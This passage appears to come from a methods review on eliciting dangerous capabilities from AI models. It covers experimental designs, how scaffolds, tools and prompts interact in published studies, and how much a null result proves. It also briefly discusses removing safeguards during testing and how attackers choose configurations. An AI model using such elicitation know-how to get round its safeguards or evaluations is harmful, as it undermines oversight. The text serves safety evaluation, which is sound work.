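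In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) made that comparison for models that answer questions about images. They degraded the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 joint ones. For two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that survived all 40 single changes failed under at least one joint change. When Wan and Wang re-ran the recorded failures, about 90% recurred.

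They then asked how many of these vulnerable questions each method would find with 25 joint tests per question.

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random selection, but testing the strongest changes first beat all 64 arrays that Wan and Wang tried. They treated the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the question change as four factors. An array that covers every pair of settings across these factors may still miss the combination of all four that causes a failure. If they had instead treated each degraded image as a level of one factor and each degraded question as a level of another, pairwise coverage would have required all 400 joint tests. What pairwise coverage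 guarantees therefore depends on how the tester divides the settings into factors.

The learned order worked best because combinations that broke other models tended to break the new one too. Capability evaluators could similarly start with combinations that brought out abilities in earlier models. This would save runs, but it would favour combinations already known to work, and the finding, which comes from small image models, might not hold for frontier agents.

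### Repeats when success is random

A covering array guarantees that a combination is tested, but that is enough to find the behaviour only if the combination always produces it. JMP's software guide *Overview of Covering Arrays* states this assumption when it defines how a combination causes failures. The assumption does not hold for language models, which may not show the behaviour every time the combination is present.

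Suppose the right combination produces the behaviour in 20% of runs. The chance of missing it in all n runs is 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% for 13 runs and 4.4% for 14. An evaluator therefore needs 14 repeats of each combination for at least a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, which turns the 6-run array into 84 runs and the 12-run array into 168.

The smallest array is then no longer the design that needs the fewest runs. Its 12 runs include all eight combinations of any three factors' settings, but at least four of those combinations appear only once, so the array must be repeated 14 times, for a total of 168 runs. The 32-run fractional factorial includes each combination four times. Repeating it four times takes 128 runs and gives each combination 16 attempts, which would all fail to show the behaviour only 2.8% of the time. Even 128 random configurations, run once each, would miss a behaviour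 that needs three particular settings only 3.9% of the time. When success is random, evaluators should usually spend extra runs on new configurations before repeating old ones.

### Adaptive search

All of these designs fix their configurations in advance. An adaptive search chooses each test in light of earlier results, which is also how *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines adaptive probing of a language model. Adaptive OFAT is a simple example. Three more powerful kinds are relevant to elicitation:

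- *Prompt optimisers* have a language model rewrite a prompt, score each version on practice tasks, and use the best versions as material for the next round.
- *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts the score of each untested configuration along with its uncertainty, and runs the one with the best prospects of beating the current record.
- *Automated scaffold search* has an agent revise the software and instructions around a model.

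The GEOS researchers tried a limited version of scaffold search. A coding agent read the scores and transcripts of earlier versions, rewrote the instructions, cheatsheet and other contents of the added components, and kept the revisions that improved the score. On ten harder tasks set aside for the final test, the resulting version scored 0.789, compared with 0.720 for the agent without the added components and 0.783 for the best version assembled by hand. The difference between the automatic and manual designs is smaller than the variation between runs.

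All three methods need differences between scores, so they can't use scores to guide the search until a run succeeds. If every configuration has scored zero, a prompt optimiser has no best version to build on. Bayesian optimisation predicts roughly zero everywhere, so it can choose between untested configurations only by their uncertainty, which does little more than spread the runs out. In the ten-factor example, where the right combination succeeds 60% of the time, a search that chose configurations at random would need about 13 runs on average to get its first success if m is 3, 53 if m is 5, and 1,707 if m is 10.

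Partial credit can shorten this phase. Suppose the task has m stages, each needed factor unlocks one stage, and the score counts completed stages. The search tries the factors one at a time and keeps any that gets the agent further. In the worst case, each pass through the remaining factors finds only one that is needed. Ignoring noise, the search tests at most 41 configurations when m is 5 (a baseline plus 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6) and 56 when m is 10. Without partial credit, the behaviour appears in only one of 1,024 configurations when m is 10.

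Many failed attempts still complete part of the task. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports that the most common failure in a car-control system built on GPT-5 was leaving out part of the user's request. Under pass/fail scoring, this counts the same as doing nothing, while a count of completed actions shows how close the system came.

But partial credit can reward progress that doesn't lead to success. On the 17 GEOS tasks used to choose components, the cheatsheet and callable check together raised the average score from 0.910 to 0.921, while the number of essentially perfect files fell from 7 to 6 out of 51. Partial credit can also be too coarse to help. One of the ten harder tasks in the final test scored 0.013 in every configuration tried on it, so a search using that task alone would have had no score differences to guide it.

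A null result from an adaptive search is also hard to interpret. The search concentrates on configurations that early results suggest are promising, so its coverage depends on luck and on the optimiser's assumptions. An evaluator who wants both broad coverage and an adaptive search could start with a covering array or a fractional factorial, then give the optimiser any nonzero scores.

### Why the best of many configurations looks too good

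Once scores do vary, the highest one is usually an overestimate, because chance tends to have raised it. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true success rate of 30%, and an evaluator tests each one 50 times. The standard error is 6.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate. The top-scoring configuration will therefore appear to succeed about 42% of the time, on average. With 100 configurations, the figure rises to about 46%.

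Fresh runs of the winner remove this inflation, which is why the international network's guidance is to hold back some test items until tuning is over. In the GEOS study, X and M together had the highest score on the tasks used to choose components, but on the ten harder tasks the pair scored 0.768, the lowest of the five versions with added components that the researchers tested there. The tasks must also stay hidden from the search. An earlier cheatsheet included the names of 13 of the 17 selection tasks before the researchers added a check for such leaks.

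For a negative claim, the inflation is a safe error because it makes the model look more capable. A more serious danger is that noise hides the best configuration. Suppose one of the 20 configurations has a true success rate of 40% and the other 19 have a rate of 30%. With 50 attempts each, the better one scores highest in only about 40% of searches. Otherwise, the evaluator retests a weaker configuration, measures a success rate of about 30%, and underestimates what the model can do.

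Evaluators can reduce this risk by retesting several leading configurations. In the HotpotQA factorial, the top three scored 0.284, 0.271 and 0.254. With 100 questions, each score could have a standard error of up to about 0.045, so all three would be worth retesting.

### The designs on the ten-factor example

The table compares the designs for ten on/off factors. The run counts exclude repeats, and the guarantees cover which combinations a design includes, not whether the behaviour appears when they are run. The percentages for the three-way and four-way arrays can be calculated by counting, because five on/off factors have 32 possible combinations and each run can include only one of them.

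| Design | Runs | Guarantee | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict OFAT | 11 | Every single change from the baseline | Anything that needs two or more changes |
| Pairwise covering array | 6 | Every pair of settings | A quarter of the sets of three "on" factors and 88% of the sets of five, in the array above |
| Three-way covering array | 12 | Every triple of settings | At least 62% of the combinations of any five factors |
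| Four-way covering array | 24 | Every combination of four settings | At least 25% of the combinations of any five factors |
| Resolution IV fraction | 32 | Every triple, four times each | Some combinations of four or more; cannot tell some pair interactions apart |
| Ten Morris paths | 110 | None, but an 87.5% chance of reaching a combination of five | Behaviours that need many settings at once |
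| Variance-based analysis (N = 1,000) | 12,000 | None, but estimates each factor's share of the variance | Rare combinations, which add little variance |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Every combination of the listed levels | Factors and levels that nobody listed |
| Adaptive search | Chosen by the evaluator | None | Behaviours with no partial progress to follow |

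## How strongly elicitation settings interact in tested AI systems

If the effects of prompts, tools and scaffolds mostly add up, an evaluator loses little by changing one setting at a time, and larger designs waste runs. Researchers can check this by testing settings in combination. A few experiments do so, for example by crossing tools with planning instructions, and their results show what an OFAT search on a single model would miss. Most of the large experiments instead vary one setting across many models and tasks. Their results help an evaluator decide whether the best scaffold for one model will suit another, but don't show how the scaffold interacts with other settings.

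### Five agent components in all 32 combinations

The most complete crossing of elicitation settings is in *More Is Not Always Better*, by Ming Liu, whose HotpotQA scores for a small Llama model came up earlier. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and the score measures how well the words of the answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. Liu built agents from five blocks of instructions:

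- *Tools*: commands to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer
- *Planning*: instructions to work out what information is missing before each action
- *Memory*: a running record of facts and searches
- *Structured reasoning*: a fixed format for evidence, gaps and next steps
- *Reflection*: questions about progress after each step

Liu fitted a model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount. It explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raised this to 93.7%, but made predictions worse for configurations left out of the fitting, where the share of variance explained fell from 87.2% to 74.8%. Liu concludes that the components' effects are mainly additive.

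Almost all of that fit comes from one component, tools. Agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them 0.043, and this difference accounts for 86% of the variance. Among the 16 configurations with tools, which are the only ones a serious evaluator would use, the separate effects of the other four components account for 37% of the variance. The other 63% is interaction and noise. The pairwise model's failure is only weak evidence against interactions, because a model with 16 parameters fitted to 32 data points can easily overfit even when some of the interactions are real.

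The tool block contains the command for submitting an answer, which partly explains why agents without it score so low. Planning or reflection can hardly help an agent that has no proper way to submit its answer. An evaluator who adds either one to the bare model is therefore testing it where it is least likely to show an effect.

### What each one-at-a-time search would have chosen

Liu published all 32 HotpotQA scores for both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, so each kind of search can be replayed. Each search tests six configurations. Strict and adaptive OFAT start from the bare model, and removal starts from the agent with all five components.

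| Search | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict OFAT, best configuration tested | Tools: 0.284 | Tools: 0.369 |
| Strict OFAT, then everything that helped by itself | Tools, memory, reasoning, reflection: 0.213 | Tools, memory: 0.412 |
| Adaptive OFAT, average over all 120 orders | 0.244 (range 0.180–0.284) | 0.421 (range 0.399–0.441) |
| Removal, best configuration tested | All except memory: 0.254 | All except memory: 0.434 |
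| Removal, then without everything that hurt | Tools, reasoning, reflection: 0.271 | Tools: 0.369 |
| Best of all 32 | Tools: 0.284 | Tools, reflection: 0.441 |

On the 8B model, strict OFAT finds the best configuration immediately. But if the evaluator then combines all four settings that helped individually, the score is lower than their separate gains predict (0.213 instead of 0.367) and well below the score with tools alone.

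On the 70B model, strict one-factor-at-a-time search picks a configuration that ranks 15th of the 16 with tools. Reflection lowers the bare model's score from 0.101 to 0.079, so an evaluator would discard it, yet it raises the score of the agent with only tools from 0.369 to 0.441. Removing components one at a time from the full agent can also mislead. The full agent scores 0.372, and removing any one of the four components other than tools improves that score, but removing all four lowers it to 0.369.

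The result of adaptive OFAT depends on the order in which the evaluator tries the components. On the 8B model, 30 of the 120 possible orders end at the best configuration, and the worst orders end at 0.180. On the 70B model, every order ends at a better configuration than the one strict OFAT chooses.

On the 70B model, strict OFAT recovers 79% of the gap between the bare agent and the best one, and adaptive OFAT recovers 94% on average. Strict OFAT would still have put the model below a danger threshold of 0.40, although eight of the 32 configurations score above that threshold.

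### Noise in the published scores

Each of those scores comes from a single pass through 100 questions, so some of the apparent interactions are probably due to chance. Liu repeated important configurations of the 8B agent with ten random seeds. The score with tools alone fell from 0.284 to an average of 0.233. Some drop was to be expected, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The score with everything except memory fell from 0.254 to 0.170, moving that configuration from third overall to last among the eleven with published averages.

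Tools alone still beat the full agent by 0.056 on average, a statistically significant difference, but the gap varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.064. A gap of 0.056 in a single pass could easily be due to chance, and many steps in the replayed searches depend on smaller gaps.

The same caution applies to the most dramatic result in *More Is Not Always Better*, that components can switch from harmful to helpful. Liu compared what each component added to a smaller set with what it added to a larger set containing the smaller one. The gain was larger in the larger set in 183 of 325 comparisons, or 56%. If the effects were perfectly additive, noise alone would produce about 50%, which falls within Liu's 95% interval of 43% to 66%.

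In the leading example, structured reasoning lowers the score by about 0.07 when added to tools, but raises it by 0.094 when added to planning, tools and reflection. The 0.094 rise is based on a score of 0.254 for the configuration with all four, which later averaged 0.170. Using that average, the gain is only 0.010 if the configuration without structured reasoning really scores 0.160, as it did in the single pass.

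Another interaction appears weaker when scores are averaged over ten seeds. In the single-pass results, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score of the agent with tools, and adding the two losses predicts a score of 0.145 for the agent with all three components. The actual score was 0.271, which is 0.126 higher. In the ten-seed averages, the predicted score is 0.175 and the actual score is 0.220, a difference of 0.045. These figures are consistent with either a modest interaction or none.

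### A benchmark where the combination mattered more

Liu also ran the 8B agent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured the share of correct answers.

| Components | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tools | 0.22 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.33 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.43 |
| Tools, memory, reasoning, reflection | 0.42 |
| All five | 0.24 |

The best configuration scores almost twice as high as either the simplest agent with tools (0.22) or the fullest agent (0.24). An evaluator who tried only those two might reasonably have concluded that scaffolding made little difference. Adding planning to the other four components lowers the score by 18 points, compared with an average drop of about 6 points across all combinations.

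These scores also come from one pass through 100 questions, but the gap between 0.43 and 0.24 is statistically significant (p = 0.010). The result on this benchmark is therefore better evidence than the HotpotQA result that a combination can matter.

In the published GSM8K scores, adding reflection to tools raises accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43. This contradicts Liu's claim that a search starting from tools would stop there because every single addition lowers the score. Adaptive OFAT, which builds on each improvement, could follow that path to the best combination. Removing planning from the full agent would get close in one step, with a score of 0.42. GSM8K is therefore a case against strict OFAT and against testing only the fullest agent, but not against adaptive OFAT.

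The interactions may shrink in more capable models. When Liu tested eight configurations of Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, the model scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components. But every agent in the study was limited to four steps of up to 256 new tokens each. Planning and memory can't help much in such a short task, so evaluators can't learn much from Haiku's flat result about agents that work for hours.

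Averages over questions also hide interactions. Liu looked at 19 HotpotQA questions that the 8B agent answered well with tools alone but failed with every component on. In 13 of them, adding one component to the tools did no harm while adding another caused a failure, and no single component caused all the failures. Paraphrasing the instruction blocks also changed the ranking of six configurations, with rank correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions. Some of that change is noise, but wording is itself an elicitation factor, and the 32 combinations all used the same wording.

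### Instructions, examples and formatting

Experiments on prompts can cover far more combinations because each run takes little compute. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, tested 8,192 prompts on a single sum, "3+2=". They combined each of eight instruction options (one was no instruction) with every possible subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. For each prompt, they calculated a score from the probability that the model's next token would be "5".

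Their regressions explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong examples hurt both models, but correct examples and sensible instructions did not always help. According to the abstract, these fits come from individual portions of the prompt, while Liu describes the same regression as including pairs of portions.

Either way, about a quarter of the variation is left unexplained. It can't be sampling noise, because Lauziere and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models, so the same prompt should always get the same score. It must come mostly from interactions that the regression leaves out, plus any small effects that the fitting procedure discarded. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that effects do not simply add up, but this experiment is also the least like a capability evaluation, because it tested two modest models on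 a simple sum.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured interactions between the words of a question rather than between elicitation settings. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner. They masked the words in every combination, recorded the log-odds of the right answer each time, and calculated what each group of words contributed beyond the contributions of the smaller groups within it. They then changed minor details of the prompt template, such as capital letters and separators, and repeated the calculation for 50 open models.

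When changing the template altered the model's answer, about half of the important word interactions reversed direction, and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. Most of the important interactions shifted considerably even when the answer did not change. A formatting change that doesn't affect the score may therefore still alter how a model responds to parts of the question, and it might matter once the evaluator changes something else. This last point is conjecture, which Qin and colleagues did not test.

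The paper underplays a limit of its method. The decomposition has at least one term for every masked version of the question, so it can reproduce any system's outputs exactly. A perfect match therefore doesn't prove that the terms describe the model's internal reasoning.

One result from Qin and colleagues concerns two elicitation settings, worked examples and formatting. Adding a single example to the prompt made word interactions much less sensitive to formatting, and further examples usually had a smaller effect. The importance of formatting therefore depends on whether the prompt contains examples. An evaluator who tests formats without examples may spend effort on a factor that hardly matters once examples are added. However, Qin and colleagues measured the effect on word interactions, and the effect on accuracy could be smaller.

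### Scaffolds across safety benchmarks

The largest experiment on scaffolds measures safety-related behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
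- *Multi-agent*, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- *Map-reduce*, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The table gives the share of their variance due to each source, including the combined effect of all three factors, which Gringras estimated separately.

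| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark together | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark together | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model and scaffold together | 0.5% |
| All three together | About 0.8% |

Even a large effect accounts for a small share of the variance in pass/fail results. A setting that raises a success rate from 40% to 60% accounts for only 4%, because most of the variation is between successes and failures at the same setting. The scaffold's own share of 0.5% is therefore more informative when compared with the other rows. The interactions that involve the scaffold add up to about 2.8%, roughly six times its share by itself, so most of what a scaffold does depends on the model and the benchmark.

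Map-reduce changed the overall share of non-sycophantic answers by just 0.4 points, but this average hid large, opposite changes in individual models. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. On the truthfulness benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2's best and worst scaffolds were 47.5 points apart.

Much of the map-reduce effect comes from a design flaw: when the model split up a multiple-choice question, the parts usually lacked the answer options. When Gringras restored the options in a test of 200 bias and truthfulness questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. An evaluator who changes the scaffold may therefore also change the question format without realizing it.

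A smaller experiment in the same paper tests every combination of these two settings. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each form both directly and through a scaffold that gave three workers the whole question and combined their answers. Each of the four arms had 1,100 answers.

| | Direct | Combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 correct or safe | 772 correct or safe |
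| Open-ended | 843 correct or safe | 837 correct or safe |

The interaction is about half a percentage point, so when the scaffold leaves the question intact, the effects of scaffold and format are almost perfectly additive on average. The two formats were scored differently, so the gap between the rows partly reflects the scoring. This affects the interaction less, because each comparison of scaffolds stays within one format.

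Averages can also hide changes in which questions a model gets right. On a set of factual questions Gringras used as a control, map-reduce changed accuracy by less than one point, but 31% of answers switched between right and wrong. About 15% went from wrong to right, which matters to an evaluator who counts a question as solved if the model gets it right in any configuration. The questions had only two options, though, so guessing could account for many of the switches.

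### Scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and multi-step reasoning, is closer to a capability evaluation. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds, giving each combination three attempts at each of 139 questions. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that could send work back to the actor, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. These are the success rates on the harder questions, counting runs that ended in technical errors as failures.

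| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's headline figure is a 28-point gap between scaffolds for Opus. It excludes runs affected by a software fault that occurred only with the Claude models, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures gives the 14-point gap in the table. The fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed earlier steps from a run, so the excluded runs were probably longer than average and may have been on harder questions. The true gap may therefore lie between the two figures.

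Another weakness of the comparison with ReAct is that the tools also differed. The ReAct agent had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any difference between ReAct and the others could therefore come from the scaffold, the tools or an interaction between them. Strict OFAT is meant to prevent this mistake by changing only one setting at a time.

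The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is cleaner. Averaged over the five models, they differ by only about 2 points. But the rater design scores 20 points higher than the fixed plan with Haiku and 11 points lower with Gemini, and both differences are larger than chance would readily explain. This interaction doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because the order of the two scaffolds also reverses in log-odds.

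The scaffold's effect also depended on question difficulty. On the easier questions, excluding faulty runs, Opus's scores with the three scaffolds were within 3 points of one another. The gap was many times larger on the harder questions, so an evaluator who compared scaffolds only on the easier ones could have decided that the scaffold was unimportant and stopped varying it. Starace kept extended reasoning off throughout, partly to control costs, so the results may differ for models that reason at length before acting.

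### Estimating interactions from small samples

Agent runs are too expensive for most evaluators to repeat these experiments at full size. UK AISI's *HiBayES* is a statistical framework designed for small, uneven sets of results. It fits one statistical model to all the runs, with separate levels for the language model, the subject area and the task. Hierarchical models like this pull an estimate based on only a few runs towards the average for similar tasks, which makes extreme results less misleading.

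UK AISI fitted statistical models to results from four AI models answering GAIA questions at different levels of reasoning effort. Many tasks were solved every time or never, so the best-fitting statistical model allowed the chance of success to vary more widely than an ordinary binomial model does. More reasoning effort helped some of the AI models and not others, which means the effect of reasoning effort depended on the AI model. This result doesn't show how reasoning effort interacts with a scaffold or a token budget.

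Evaluators could use the same approach to look for interactions between settings. They would fit one statistical model with a term for an interaction, such as tools combined with reflection, and another without it, then compare how well each predicts the results. Liu made a similar comparison, but with only 32 average scores. The 3,200 answers behind those scores contain much more information because they show which questions each configuration got right. A hierarchical model fitted to those answers could separate differences between questions from differences between configurations, and might settle whether the HotpotQA interactions are real.

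Like the emulators described earlier, the framework cannot reveal how two settings combine if nobody has run them together.

### Small average interactions and large exceptions

These experiments give some support to both OFAT and global methods. One setting often dominates, and changing it alone reveals this. The dominant setting was tools in Liu's agents and compiler feedback in the Lean experiment described earlier. Effects were close to additive in the search system with 16 combinations and in the experiment that crossed scaffold with question format. OFAT, particularly in its adaptive form, looks reasonable for an evaluator who wants to find a good configuration with few runs.

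But averages are a poor guide to the highest score a model can reach. In Liu's 70B agent, tools account for more than 97% of the variance in scores, yet strict OFAT still ended 7 points below the best configuration. On GSM8K, enabling tools alone scored 21 points below the best configuration.

None of these experiments found an ability that appeared only when several settings were changed together, which is the case in which strict OFAT fails completely. This is only slightly reassuring, because nobody designed the experiments to find such an ability. They used benchmarks on which the models already succeeded fairly often with one or two settings changed. A null result arises on a task where the model does not succeed at all. On such a task, the effects could be additive in log-odds and still be undetectable when settings are changed one at a time, as in the earlier five-factor example.

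These results suggest how wide the safety margin recommended earlier should be. Interactions of the size measured so far could close the gap if an OFAT search ends 10 points below a danger threshold, but not if it ends 30 points below.

### Combinations that researchers have not tested

Published experiments have crossed only a few of the elicitation factors listed at the start. The table covers experiments that crossed one elicitation setting with another, and leaves out comparisons across models or tasks.

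| Elicitation factor | Crossed with |
|---|---|
| Prompt style | Tools, in *More Is Not Always Better*; worked examples, in the work of Lauziere and colleagues |
| Tools | Prompt components, in *More Is Not Always Better*; other tools, in the Lean experiment |
| Scaffold | Question format, in the smaller experiment by Gringras |
| Feedback | Search and draft translations, in the Lean experiment, where the feedback was compiler messages |
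| Token budget | Nothing found |
| Reasoning effort | Nothing found |
| Number of attempts | Nothing found |
| Safeguards | Nothing found |
| Further training | Nothing found |

The last five are among the settings that evaluators of dangerous capabilities rely on most, and there are good reasons to expect them to interact. More reasoning uses up the token budget, as it did for METR's over-careful agent. A model that refuses a task will fail whatever its tools or scaffold, so every other setting looks useless until the evaluator removes the safeguards. Fine-tuning could teach a model to use a tool it previously handled badly, or make a long prompt unnecessary.

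A first test can be small. Varying token budget, reasoning effort, scaffold and number of attempts at two levels each gives 16 configurations. An evaluator could start with the eight-configuration fraction used in the GEOS study, then run some of the other eight if the results pointed to a large interaction. The tasks should be ones the model completes some of the time.

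## How much evidence a null result carries

When no run succeeds, an evaluator has only a list of configurations and a count of failures, and cannot measure effects or interactions. The count can still support a numerical claim about how rare the behaviour is, but that claim covers only what the evaluator sampled. It should change our view of the model only if a capable model would probably have succeeded at least once.

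### The bound from zero successes

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p in each of n independent runs. The chance that every run fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p grows. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record, meaning no successes at all, would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut to surgeons who have seen more than 30 patients without a disaster in a given operation.

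| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Some papers give slightly higher figures because they use a two-sided interval. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable robot skills, gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the failure rate after 100 episodes without a failure, compared with a one-sided bound of 3.0%. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes would have a 37% chance of passing a rule of "no aborts in 100 episodes". One skill that passed did abort when the robot later reused it.

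When events are rare and samples are small, the expected result is to see none. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) used set failure rates in groups of 50 trials. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 95% of groups should contain no failures, and all 30 groups contained none. The paper's hypothesis had predicted that behaviour would collapse at these rates, and groups without failures would have looked exactly like that collapse.

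The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds in later calculations, in order to be conservative, may lead to worse decisions. Bayesian estimates avoid this problem but depend on the starting assumptions. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1.0%, while two standard "neutral" priors give average rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

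### What 300 clean runs cover

In the example with ten on/off factors, a behaviour appears in 60% of runs when m particular factors are all on and never otherwise. An OFAT evaluator with 300 runs can test the baseline and each of the ten single changes about 27 times. If every run fails, the average success rate over those eleven configurations is below about 1%, and none of them has a rate above 10.5%, the bound for 27 runs without a success. The other 1,013 configurations are untested and could have any success rate.

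If the evaluator instead picks a configuration at random from all 1,024 before each run, every run has the same chance of success, equal to the average rate over the whole space. 300 runs without a success then put an upper bound of 1.0% on that average. This requires no assumption about how the factors combine. If the behaviour needs five factors, the average is 1.9%, and 300 random runs would all fail only 0.3% of the time.

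Neither search bounds the success rate of the worst configuration. An average below 1% is compatible with ten configurations that succeed every time. If the behaviour needs all ten factors and then appears in 60% of runs, the average is 0.06%, and 300 random runs will include no successes 84% of the time. The evaluator would then correctly report an average below 1% but miss the configuration that succeeds in most runs. To show without further assumptions that no configuration succeeds more than 10% of the time, the evaluator would need 29 runs without a success in every configuration, or 29,696 in total. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about all of it in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*.

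Attackers don't choose configurations at random. If they concentrated on the 100 most effective ones, their success rate could be as high as 10% even if the average across all configurations is 1%. An evaluator who knows which configurations attackers prefer should sample those more often and report the sampling probabilities.

NIST makes a similar distinction for test questions in a publication on statistical models for evaluation. According to the news site Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a wider population of similar questions. The result of an OFAT search is like benchmark accuracy because it covers only a fixed set, in this case eleven configurations.

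### Testing a claim against a threshold

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference) treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, say 1%, and presumes that the model succeeds at least that often. The evaluator may reject this presumption only if a model at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of producing as few successes as were observed. That takes 299 runs if there are no successes and 473 if there is one.

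The test can also fail a model that should pass. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 299 runs, and a model with a rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance. Planning for 473 runs and allowing one success raises the 0.1% model's chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test, to 92%.

Power also matters for the smaller null results within a search, such as a log entry that a setting made no difference. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of agents whose tools fail silently, reports for each null comparison the smallest effect the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. With 50 to 114 pairs of runs, this was between 17 and 23 percentage points. An evaluator who drops a setting after a comparison of that size could easily miss a 10-point gain.

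Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the results after each run and stops once they are clear enough. The procedure compares how likely the results are at two rates, the threshold and some lower rate. In their analysis, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But the saving depends on the lower rate, which someone has to choose. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which deals with driver assistance and automated driving, calls one such choice arbitrary and shows that it strongly affects the amount of testing.

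Suppose an evaluator stops when the results are 20 times as likely at the lower rate as at the 1% threshold. If the lower rate is 0.1%, this takes 332 clean runs, 30% fewer than the fixed plan's 473. If the lower rate is 0.5%, this takes 595. Sequential testing can take fewer runs than plans that allow for a few successes, but no choice of lower rate brings the number below 299, because a model at the threshold would produce a shorter clean record more than 5% of the time.

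Evaluators usually test for several capabilities, which gives them several chances to be wrong. If a model's rate is just above the 1% threshold on each of ten capabilities, the chance that at least one search of 299 runs comes out clean is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the permitted 5% by the number of capabilities, which for ten raises the requirement from 299 clean runs to 528 for each capability. Simes's is less strict when many of the results are clean. An evaluator who makes a single claim, that all ten rates are below 1%, and makes it only if all ten searches are clean, needs no correction. If that claim is false, at least one capability exceeds the threshold, and the search for that capability would come out clean at most 5% of the time.

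Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by policy claims based on them. Their abstract doesn't name these evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to others. Google DeepMind made 10 to 50 attempts per cybersecurity evaluation. If every attempt in an evaluation failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 26% for 10 attempts and 5.8% for 50. That could support a claim that success is uncommon in the configuration tested, but not that it happens less than 1% of the time.

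### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much more confident a regulator should be in a model, which an upper bound doesn't show. The ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold.

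For n independent trials without a harmful output, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Here p₁ is the rate of harmful outputs in a dangerous model and p₀ is the rate in an acceptable one. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark, and supposes that p₁ is 0.1% and p₀ is 0.05%. If none of the prompts produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability of danger to about 43%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result divides the odds of danger by nearly 14.

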